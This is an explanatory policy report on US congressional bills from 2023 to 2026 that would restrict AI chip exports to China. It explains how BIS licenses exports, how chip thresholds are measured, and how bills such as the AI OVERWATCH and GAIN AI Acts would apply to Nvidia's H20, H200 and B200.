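# Congressional Bills on AI Chip Export Controls, 2023 to 2026

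## How AI chip exports are licensed and what Congress can change

Export controls are rules that require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the executive branch writes nearly all the rules on AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Congress gave it that power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to decide which chips need an export license, for which destinations, and which applicants get one. Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced bills that would take back some of these decisions or attach conditions to them. Most of the bills target China. The chips come mainly from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, and to a lesser extent from AMD. By early December 2026, three export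 bills were set to be added to the annual defense bill.

### What the 2018 act delegates

ECRA grants powers to control exports but sets no chip thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened China to Nvidia's H200 chip, cites two sections of the act as its authority. Section 1753 authorizes the bureau to regulate exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. Section 1754 allows it to keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, and take any other action necessary to carry out the act, unless another law forbids it. Section 1762 exempts such rules from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments first, so policy on a whole class of chips can change within days. The bureau announced the H200 rule on January 13, 2026,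 and it took effect on January 15.

These powers extend to goods made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over certain items that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. For advanced chips, it claims jurisdiction over shipments to any country, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

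The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls sales by product and by buyer. Products that need a license for some destinations go on the Commerce Control List. Foreign companies that BIS has reasonable cause to think are acting against US security or foreign policy go on the Entity List, and sales to them then need individual licenses (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). A list of names can miss a business that a listed company sells off. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese technology company Huawei, which sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed business with American suppliers. For advanced chips, BIS closed part of this gap with a test based on headquarters. Since November 17, 2023, sales of these chips to companies headquartered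 in China or another arms-embargoed country have needed a license, even when the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

### How an application moves through the government

An exporter applies to BIS for a license, stating the product, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, governs the review. BIS has nine days for a first screening, then refers the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

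If the departments agree, BIS issues the decision. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair, from Commerce, hears the other departments but is not bound by their votes. A department that loses there has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials at the assistant secretary level decide by majority. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, excluding certain delays, such as the time the applicant takes to answer questions.

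The House Foreign Affairs Committee thought that the Operating Committee too often overrode other agencies because Commerce was both its chair and one of its members, according to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win-at-All-Costs Approach* (2024). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's own report (2024) complained of a "fossilized licensing bureaucracy" whose officials acted as the voice of business. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals. These sources are anonymous, but their account is consistent with a system whose formal steps leave the department's leaders a lot of discretion.

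Reviewers do not start each case from nothing. BIS publishes a review policy for each class of exports, which fixes the direction in which they lean:

- Under a presumption of approval, the applicant gets the license unless someone finds a reason to refuse.
- Under case-by-case review, the departments weigh each application without a starting preference.
- Under a presumption of denial, the starting answer is no, and the applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception.

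BIS can still approve a license under a presumption of denial, but the presumption discourages companies from applying. When BIS moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. BIS created the presumption and can drop it without asking Congress, and several of the bills respond to this power.

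### How the rules measure a chip

Two measures decide how strictly the rules treat a chip, and both recur throughout the bills. BIS built its thresholds on them in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Total processing performance (TPP) stands for raw computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and most of an AI model's arithmetic consists of these operations. The industry counts each one as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, often about twice as fast when the length halves, and multiplying by bit length roughly cancels that advantage. If a chip handles several lengths,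 the highest result counts. Manufacturers' data sheets usually include the factor of 2 already, so a reader can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, excluding figures that assume "sparse" data, in which the chip skips zeros.

Performance density relates that power to size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The area is in square millimeters and includes only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors (roughly the 16-nanometer generation and later). For example, a chip that performs 500 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers would have a TPP of 2 × 500 × 8 = 8,000. If its applicable area were 800 square millimeters, its performance density would be 8,000 / 800 = 10.

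The 2023 rule put a data-center chip in the most tightly controlled category if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its performance density reached 5.92. The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many small, efficient chips that are each under the main limit. Neither measure captures how fast a chip exchanges data with its memory, which matters a good deal for running a trained model. The January 2026 rule therefore adds a third measure, total DRAM bandwidth, in gigabytes per second.

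### The executive decisions since 2022

On October 7, 2022, BIS released the first broad controls on advanced chips for China, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. The test at that time included the speed of a chip's connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which reduced that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023, BIS released the rule with the TPP and density tests, which also covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits, with much less computing power but fast memory.

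In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended licensing to most of the world. Eighteen partner countries kept unrestricted access, most others faced caps on the total computing power they could import, and license applications for China and a few other countries still faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

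The government reversed its policy on the H20 within months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the chip to China now required a license. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. BIS dealt with the companies directly both times, so the Federal Register contains no H20 rule. The Congressional Research Service noted that the 15% share may conflict with the Constitution, which forbids federal taxes on exports, and with ECRA, which bars BIS from charging fees for licenses.

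President Trump went further on December 8, 2025, when he announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved customers in China. The bureau's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), ties the January rule to that announcement. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, which shuts out a new chip designed only for China. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must make a series of commitments and certifications, chiefly these:

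- American customers will face no delay in their orders, and production for China will not divert factory capacity from chips for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The recipient will screen its own customers and keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips over a network.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States before it leaves.

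The applicant must also list remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China and seven other places. The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. Reexports, exports from abroad and transfers inside China are still presumed to be denied, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). To qualify for the easier policy, an H200 made in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States on its way to China, which subjects it to a 25% tariff. Trump originally announced that sales would be allowed in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The tariff is formally an import duty, not an export tax or a license fee.

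On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published confidential licensing data. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Deliveries lagged behind approvals. In July, Kessler told the same committee that exports of the H200 had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

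Beijing caused much of the delay. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries under Chinese import permits in August, with most of each buyer's US-approved allowance still confined to locations outside the mainland. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also mentions an estimate that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, because $2.4 billion divided among 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either most of the stock did not come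 from that quarter's sales, or the estimate is too high.

The main data-center chips in Blackwell, Nvidia's more powerful generation, exceed both ceilings in the January rule, so license applications for them still face a presumption of denial. The open dispute is over Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Some may have bought Blackwell chips when the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule had left it unclear whether the headquarters test applied. BIS stated in guidance on May 31, 2026, that the test had applied all along. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, demanded to know why the guidance let those companies keep their chips. Kessler replied that companies without a license should report the violation themselves.

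The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license when a seller knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It also adds license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the agency with the legal power evidently does not always make the decisions.

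### What Congress can change, and by which route

Congress can amend ECRA by passing a law. Different bills would set a performance ceiling in statute, give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, extend licensing to rented computing, require location checks on exported chips, exempt trusted companies from individual licenses, or make BIS submit licenses to Congress before granting them. They often do this by adding a section to the act. For example, an amendment by Mast, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would insert a section 1758A on the control of certain chips.

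Congress can exert some influence over licensing without passing a new law. Under section 1761(h) of ECRA, the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction can demand confidential licensing records, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) confirms that the agency honors such requests. Mast relied on the chairman's powers under the same act for his disclosure in November 2026. By then, Commerce was already required to report each year on license applications involving listed companies in China and other embargoed countries, under an amendment described in Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*.

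The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee have jurisdiction over export controls. A standalone export bill normally starts in one of them, and a chair who dislikes it can decline to advance it. If the committee approves the bill, it needs floor time in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, agreement on identical text, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The reporting requirement became a standalone law in 2025, but it only required BIS to provide information. A bill that would stop sales the president has personally approved is harder to pass.

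The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) offers another route. It sets annual defense policy, and people call it a must-pass bill because Congress has enacted one every year for more than six decades. The Armed Services committees manage it. A member can attach an export measure in committee or on the floor, or persuade the committslot leaders to include it in the manager's amendment, their package of agreed changes. Negotiators can also add a measure when the two chambers settle the final text. ECRA itself became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. In September 2025 the Senate's manager's amendment included the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers first claim on chips. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, urged senators to remove it.

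Sacks's effort came before the final text was settled, when opponents of a provision have their best chance to stop it. After that, a president who objects to the provision must sign or veto the whole defense bill, and past vetoes have mostly just delayed it. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists six fiscal years since 1977 in which a president vetoed the defense bill. Congress enacted one each time, overriding Trump's veto for fiscal year 2021. To reach the final text, though, a provision needs the consent of the negotiators, who usually consult the committees with jurisdiction over it. An amendment added to the bill without going through Senate Banking may therefore still face that committee's leaders during negotiations.

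Members of Congress also attach unrelated measures to bills that must pass. In July 2026 the House passed its National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027 by 216 votes to 212, and its leaders arranged for the text sent to the Senate to include an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. A week earlier, the Senate had fallen short of the 60 votes it needed to take up its own version of the NDAA.

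## The case for writing chip limits into law

Supporters of a statutory limit on chip sales to China point to how quickly the administration has changed its own limits. Between April 2025 and January 2026, it restricted sales of the H20, allowed them again, and then allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. Congress had no part in these decisions. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, describes the reversals as a departure from the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable.

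The sponsors share this complaint but stress different dangers. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast argued that Congress should oversee chip sales "just as it does with arms sales". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, added that whichever country controls these chips will control the future of national and economic security. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, described an arms race whose winner will have global military superiority.

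Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on that committee, makes an economic argument in the same release: "we export our technology, and then China uses it, copies it", and American companies go out of business. She also objects to the chipmakers' influence on the president. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that both companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the defense bill's chip provisions. Warren had pressed Trump to confirm that Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang would not be at the negotiating table.

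Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senators Pete Ricketts (R-Nebraska) and Chris Coons (D-Delaware) wanted stricter limits than Mast first proposed. Their bills would ban certain sales, at least for some years, so that there would be no licenses for companies to lobby for or for the president to trade away.

A chip limit would be harder to lift if it were written into law. Today a company or a foreign government that wants a limit lifted has to persuade only the president, or sometimes just the head of BIS. If the limit were in law, it would also need a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate. Lobbying works on Congress too. As Khawam recounts, the GAIN AI Act passed the Senate in 2025 but was left out of the final defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. But stopping a new law is much easier than repealing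 an existing one, so chipmakers would lose their current advantage once a limit passed.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced

Mast introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 decision. The bill, H.R. 6875, would require a license for any shipment of a covered chip to a business that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one. The countries are China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The requirement would apply to shipments to a data center that Alibaba owns in Singapore, but not to a Singaporean company that rents computing power to Alibaba.

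BIS already applies a similar headquarters test, but only by regulation, which made possible the dispute over Blackwell purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries. A statutory test would apply regardless of which regulation was in force.

A chip can fall under the bill because BIS has classified it under entry 3A090 or 4A090 of the Commerce Control List, the entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, or because it is functionally equivalent to a chip in those entries. It can also qualify by meeting any one of four numerical tests:

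- TPP of 4,800 or more
- TPP of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of 1.6 or more
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 3.2 or more
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips) of at least 1,100, or a sum of the two of at least 1,700

Together, the three computing tests cover the same range of data-center chips as BIS's 2023 rule. The bandwidth test, which has no minimum for computing power, extends the bill beyond that range.

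The bill leaves out chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a TPP of about 5,300. BIS's own controls on such cards would continue, and BIS could still relax them without asking Congress. On a natural reading, the bill would still cover a data-center chip sold under a gaming label, because the chip was designed for data centers.

A license requirement would achieve little if BIS could issue general licenses, which authorize a whole class of shipments without individual applications, so the bill prohibits them. It would also terminate every existing license to ship covered chips to covered buyers on the day it became law. That would cancel any deliveries Nvidia had not yet made under the approvals that Mast published in November 2026, but the buyers would keep the chips they had already received.

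BIS would then have to deny every new application until 14 days after Congress received a national security strategy from Commerce and six other agencies. The agencies would have to determine, among other things, whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American chips, and how capable its AI would be if it relied on Chinese chips alone. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could finish it quickly to end the freeze within weeks, or leave it unfinished to keep blocking sales.

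Once the freeze ended, the original AI OVERWATCH Act let BIS license any covered chip, including Blackwell, after a 30-day review by Congress. The bill therefore put a definition and a procedure into law but no lasting limit on what China could buy.

### How three Nvidia chips fare under the tests

The tests are easier to follow with real chips. Specification sheets list the following speeds at 8-bit precision, leaving out the "sparse" figures: 296 trillion operations a second for the H20, 1,979 trillion for the H200, and 4,500 trillion for the B200, a leading Blackwell data-center chip. Multiplying each speed by the bit length, 8, gives the TPP:

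H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

The H20 and H200 use the same 814-square-millimeter die, so their performance densities are 2,368 / 814 = 2.9 and 15,832 / 814 = 19.4. The B200 joins two dies of roughly 800 square millimeters each, so its density is about 36,000 / 1,600 = 22.5.

| | H20 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | about 22.5 |
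| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | about 8,000 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| TPP of 4,800 | Below | Met | Met |
| TPP of 2,400 and density of 1.6 | Below (TPP short by 32) | Met | Met |
| TPP of 1,600 and density of 3.2 | Below (density short by 0.3) | Met | Met |
| Bandwidth test | Met | Met | Met |

The H200 and B200 meet every test. The H20 falls just over 1% short of a TPP of 2,400, and its density is about 9% too low for the remaining computing test, because Nvidia designed the chip to stay just under the 2023 limits. The H20 almost certainly meets the bandwidth test, since its memory is nearly three times as fast as the test requires, though Khawam wrote only that the test "may" cover it.

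Memory speed matters most when a chip runs a finished model. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, or the whole model 57 times, and an H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes, or the whole model 69 times. For a single user, the H20's maximum speed is only 17% lower, although it has 85% less computing power. The gap widens when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once for all of those users, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Training also depends more on arithmetic, so an H20 is a weak substitute for an H200 in both uses. But a law based only on computing power would miss much of the H20's value.

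### How a review bill became a ban

The House Foreign Affairs Committee rewrote the bill before approving it on January 21, 2026. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reported that the new version included a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China. The ban won support from Democrats who wanted more than a chance to object to individual sales. Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, backed the bill after the change, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

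Banks and Warren adopted the same design in their version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress (2026) as S. 4456 on April 30. It creates a category of "restricted" chips, for which BIS must deny every license to a covered buyer. A data-center chip belongs in it if it meets any of these conditions:

- Its TPP is 21,000 or more.
- Its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 21 or more.
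- It first went on the market after January 1, 2026, and it meets any of the three computing tests in the original bill.

The B200 is well over the bill's TPP limit of 21,000. The H200 is under it, and its density of 19.4 is a little under the limit of 21, so BIS could still license it case by case. BIS's January rule has the same TPP limit, which is just high enough to let BIS consider licensing AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, for China. The sponsors say their bill codifies Trump's own prohibition on the most capable chips, and judging by the thresholds, this is fair. BIS currently presumes it will deny licenses for chips like the B200, but it can drop that presumption at any time. The bill would require BIS to deny them.

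The condition about new chips is a response to the H20. Nvidia has twice designed a product for China to fit under a new limit, and the sponsors want to prevent a third. But the condition repeats only the computing tests and omits the bandwidth test. A new chip with the H20's computing power and even faster memory would still need a license and a congressional review, but BIS would not have to refuse the license. Khawam therefore goes too far in concluding that companies will no longer be able to design future chips around the rules. If the purpose is to stop another H20, the omission looks like a drafting gap.

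The Senate bill also made smaller changes. It dropped Venezuela from the list of countries and let the secretary of state add others under a US arms embargo. It excluded ordinary central processing units, perhaps because the bandwidth test could otherwise have covered server processors with fast memory. During the freeze, BIS would have to refuse each application within one business day. In June, Mast filed an amendment to the House defense bill with nearly identical chip definitions (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, U.S. Congress, 2026). It would also require an annual Pentagon report on the Chinese military's use of AI.

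The Blackwell provision in S. 4456 has no end date, although news reports describe it as a ban of fixed length. BIS would have to keep denying licenses for restricted chips, but after 24 months it could allow Blackwell sales by raising the thresholds that define a restricted chip. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) more precisely called the House version a ban of "at least two years".

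*Tech* (2026), a July 15 news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, said that the manager's amendment to the Senate defense bill had cut the ban from two years to 18 months. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) still gave a figure of at least 18 months on December 4, before negotiators had released the final text. Most likely, negotiators shortened the period during which BIS cannot change the thresholds. If so, the ban would again have no automatic end.

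A 24-month lock would leave the Trump administration much less time to raise the thresholds than an 18-month lock. Under S. 4456, the lock period starts when Congress receives the strategy. If Congress enacted the defense bill in late December 2026 and received the strategy immediately, a 24-month lock would last until December 2028, a few weeks before Trump's term ends. An 18-month lock would expire in June 2028, leaving his administration about seven months to raise the thresholds.

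The strategy itself could upset this timetable. S. 4456 requires it to assess China's chip production for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, and fiscal 2027 does not end until September 30, 2027. The bill does not specify whether a forecast would be enough, and lawyers will probably argue over that if the final text keeps this wording. If a forecast is not enough, the administration could not complete the strategy before October 2027. BIS would have to refuse H200 licenses until then, and even an 18-month lock would outlast Trump's term.

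### Bills with simpler bans

Ricketts and Coons introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act on December 4, 2025, four days before Trump's H200 announcement. The bill would require Commerce, for 30 months, to deny licenses for chips more powerful than those that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could already buy. Commerce could then loosen the limits, but would have to brief Congress a month before any change took effect.

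The bill would have preserved that week's policy, which allowed the H20 and forbade the H200 and Blackwell. It is stricter on the H200 than the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let BIS approve the chip again after the freeze. It is also easier to administer, because its period of denial does not depend on when an agency finishes a report.

Meeks and 13 other Democrats introduced H.R. 6879, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies (RESTRICT) Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on the same day that Mast introduced his bill. Its official purpose is to prohibit sales of the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern and to ease transfers to approved American companies abroad. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, the RESTRICT Act would require licenses for data-center chips covered by the control list's advanced-chip entries on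 January 1, 2025, and for functionally similar chips. The H20 needed no license on that date, so the bill would cover it only if BIS judged it similar enough.

The RESTRICT Act's license requirement covers more countries than Mast's. It applies to all of Country Group D, a BIS list that includes Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as well as China and Russia. It would expire after five years.

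Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would make denial the default. He introduced the No Advanced Chips for the CCP (Chinese Communist Party) Act on August 22, 2025, the month in which BIS approved H20 sales. According to congress.wiki, the bill would bar shipments of advanced AI chips to China unless Commerce approved the shipment after a security review and Congress then passed a joint resolution allowing that shipment. The review would weigh military use, human rights abuses, American jobs and the US lead in technology. The bill makes exceptions for humanitarian uses, American embassies and consulates, and chips returning to China after repair, and it would expire after three years. An amendment by Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, would also bar sales without Congress's approval.

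In practice, Krishnamoorthi's bill is close to a complete ban, because Congress would have to pass a law for every sale it wanted to permit. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act's review, by contrast, a sale proceeds unless Congress passes a law to stop it. A divided or busy Congress would block sales under Krishnamoorthi's bill by doing nothing, which makes it the firmest protection against a president who wants to trade chips for something else. It is also the least flexible, because a small order from a university would require the same act of Congress as 100,000 chips for Tencent.

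### Keeping the thresholds current

The obvious objection to all of these bills is that chips improve faster than Congress legislates. In five years, a limit that now separates the best chips from the rest may cover ordinary equipment, and Chinese companies may be making chips above it. American companies would then lose sales without denying China anything. New designs can also make a limit too loose, as the H800 and the H20 did.

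Congress has written export limits into law before, with mixed results. Khawam cites the defense act for fiscal year 1999 as proof that Congress can overrule a president who has loosened controls. In that act, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved control of them from Commerce to the State Department. The act also shows the risk of rigid laws, because it gave the president no way to move the satellites back. Congress did not restore that power until the defense act for fiscal year 2013, after years of complaints from American manufacturers that the controls were costing them sales.

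A 1997 law on computer exports is a closer parallel, and it turned out better. Congress required companies to notify the government before exporting computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to China and about 50 other countries. The law let the president raise that threshold after giving Congress 180 days' notice, and by early 2002 it was 190,000 million, or 95 times as high. Without that clause, the requirement would soon have covered ordinary office computers.

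The chip bills have similar update clauses. Under H.R. 6875, BIS could change the thresholds 18 months after the strategy reached Congress, if a majority of the Operating Committee agreed. That would constrain Commerce, which can overrule the other departments on the committee on ordinary licenses. S. 4456 lengthens the wait to 24 months and also requires that the change have no adverse impact on national security. At least 30 days before the change takes effect, Commerce must consult the two committees with jurisdiction and send them an updated strategy. The RESTRICT Act also has an update clause, according to BillTrack50's *US HR6879*.

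The waiting period applies mainly to loosening controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act covers any chip that BIS classifies under 3A090 or 4A090, and it does not fix those entries as of a particular date. If a manufacturer found a way around the numerical tests, BIS could bring the new chip under the act the same day by adding it to the control list. Taking a chip off the list would free it only if it also met none of the four numerical tests. The RESTRICT Act refers to the lists as they stood in January 2025, so for a new design it has to rely on functional similarity, a phrase that a manufacturer could contest.

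So the objection is weaker against the AI OVERWATCH Act than it first appears, because BIS could revise the thresholds after about two years. Until then they might be too strict, and how much that matters depends on how soon Chinese chips catch up with the H200 and Blackwell.

A more serious problem is that the update clause returns some of the discretion that the sponsors want to remove. After the waiting period, the departments on the Operating Committee would decide whether to raise the thresholds, and the president can fire the heads of all those departments. S. 4456 requires that a change do no harm to national security but does not say who would judge this, and congressional committees must be consulted but cannot veto the change. A president determined to sell Blackwell chips could probably get the votes. The bill would make him wait, put a revised strategy on record, and obtain the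 agreement of departments other than Commerce. These requirements are a considerably stronger check than the two days' notice that BIS gave before the H200 rule took effect, but a much weaker one than the act of Congress that Krishnamoorthi would require.

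## The case for giving American buyers first claim on chips

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would require chipmakers to offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China, and to certify that no American customer was waiting for them. It would not ban those sales. Banks and Warren sponsored the version the Senate passed in October 2025, which negotiators later dropped from the defense bill. Moolenaar led the effort in the House.

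Its sponsors argue that American buyers should not have to wait behind buyers from foreign adversaries. Banks called it "simply an American first amendment", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* quotes Warren, who wanted small businesses and startups not to have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". Moolenaar promised that no American company would be "put behind a foreign adversary buyer", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill aims to protect America’s leadership in AI chips*.

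The fullest version of the argument is a September 2025 letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, and the conservative think tank American Compass. The letter says that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell chips were sold out about 12 months ahead, and that delays pushed smaller American buyers to the back of the queue. Some analysts expected advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, to remain a bottleneck through 2028. Even a weaker chip designed for China uses memory, substrates and packaging lines that could be used to make chips for Americans, so selling it to China can delay an American order even if no American wanted that chip.

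Nvidia replied that there was no shortage. The letter quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, telling investors in August 2025 that "Everything's sold out." It adds that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could easily certify that no American was waiting, and the bill would have little effect on the company. The supporters' case depends on sales to China delaying American orders at least some of the time, which is a separate factual question. The letter also cites reports that smugglers moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months. The smuggling is evidence of Chinese demand, but smugglers do not apply for licenses, so the bill would not have recovered those chips.

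Amazon, Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic backed the bill, while Meta and Google took no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). Microsoft announced its support publicly, but officials at Amazon's cloud unit told Senate staff privately, The American Bazaar reported. Amazon and Microsoft are among Nvidia's biggest customers and would be among the first to claim chips meant for China. Another reason for their support was a clause letting trusted companies export chips without licenses, which the backers favored, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). The clause was not in the original amendment but appeared in the standalone bills of October and November 2025, shortly before the press reported Amazon's support.

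### Senate amendment 3714, step by step

Banks and Warren filed the proposal as Senate amendment 3714, which the Congressional Record prints as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*. Much of the confusion about the bill comes from mixing up its two layers.

BIS would have to require a license to send an advanced chip, or a product containing one, to any country outside its country groups A:4, A:5 and A:6. Those groups include most close American allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany, Israel and Taiwan.

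The inner layer is the priority for American buyers. It applies only when the chips are going to a country under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, or to a "country of concern". For those sales, the exporter would have to do the following before it applied for a license:

1. On deciding to make the sale, publish a notice that American buyers can see, with the terms, including the price and the quantity.
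2. Give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for all or some of the chips on the same terms.
3. Give preference to the Americans who ask.

The exporter would certify in its application that it had done this. It would also certify that it had no backlog of American requests for the same or a comparable chip, that it could not foresee the export causing such a backlog or reducing production capacity for American buyers, and that it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms. BIS would have to deny any application without the certification. It would still review certified applications as usual and could deny them.

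BIS would have 90 days to write the detailed rules. It would set up an online portal where exporters post planned sales and American buyers submit requests. It would also decide how to measure a backlog, what records companies must keep, and what penalties apply for lying or hiding facts.

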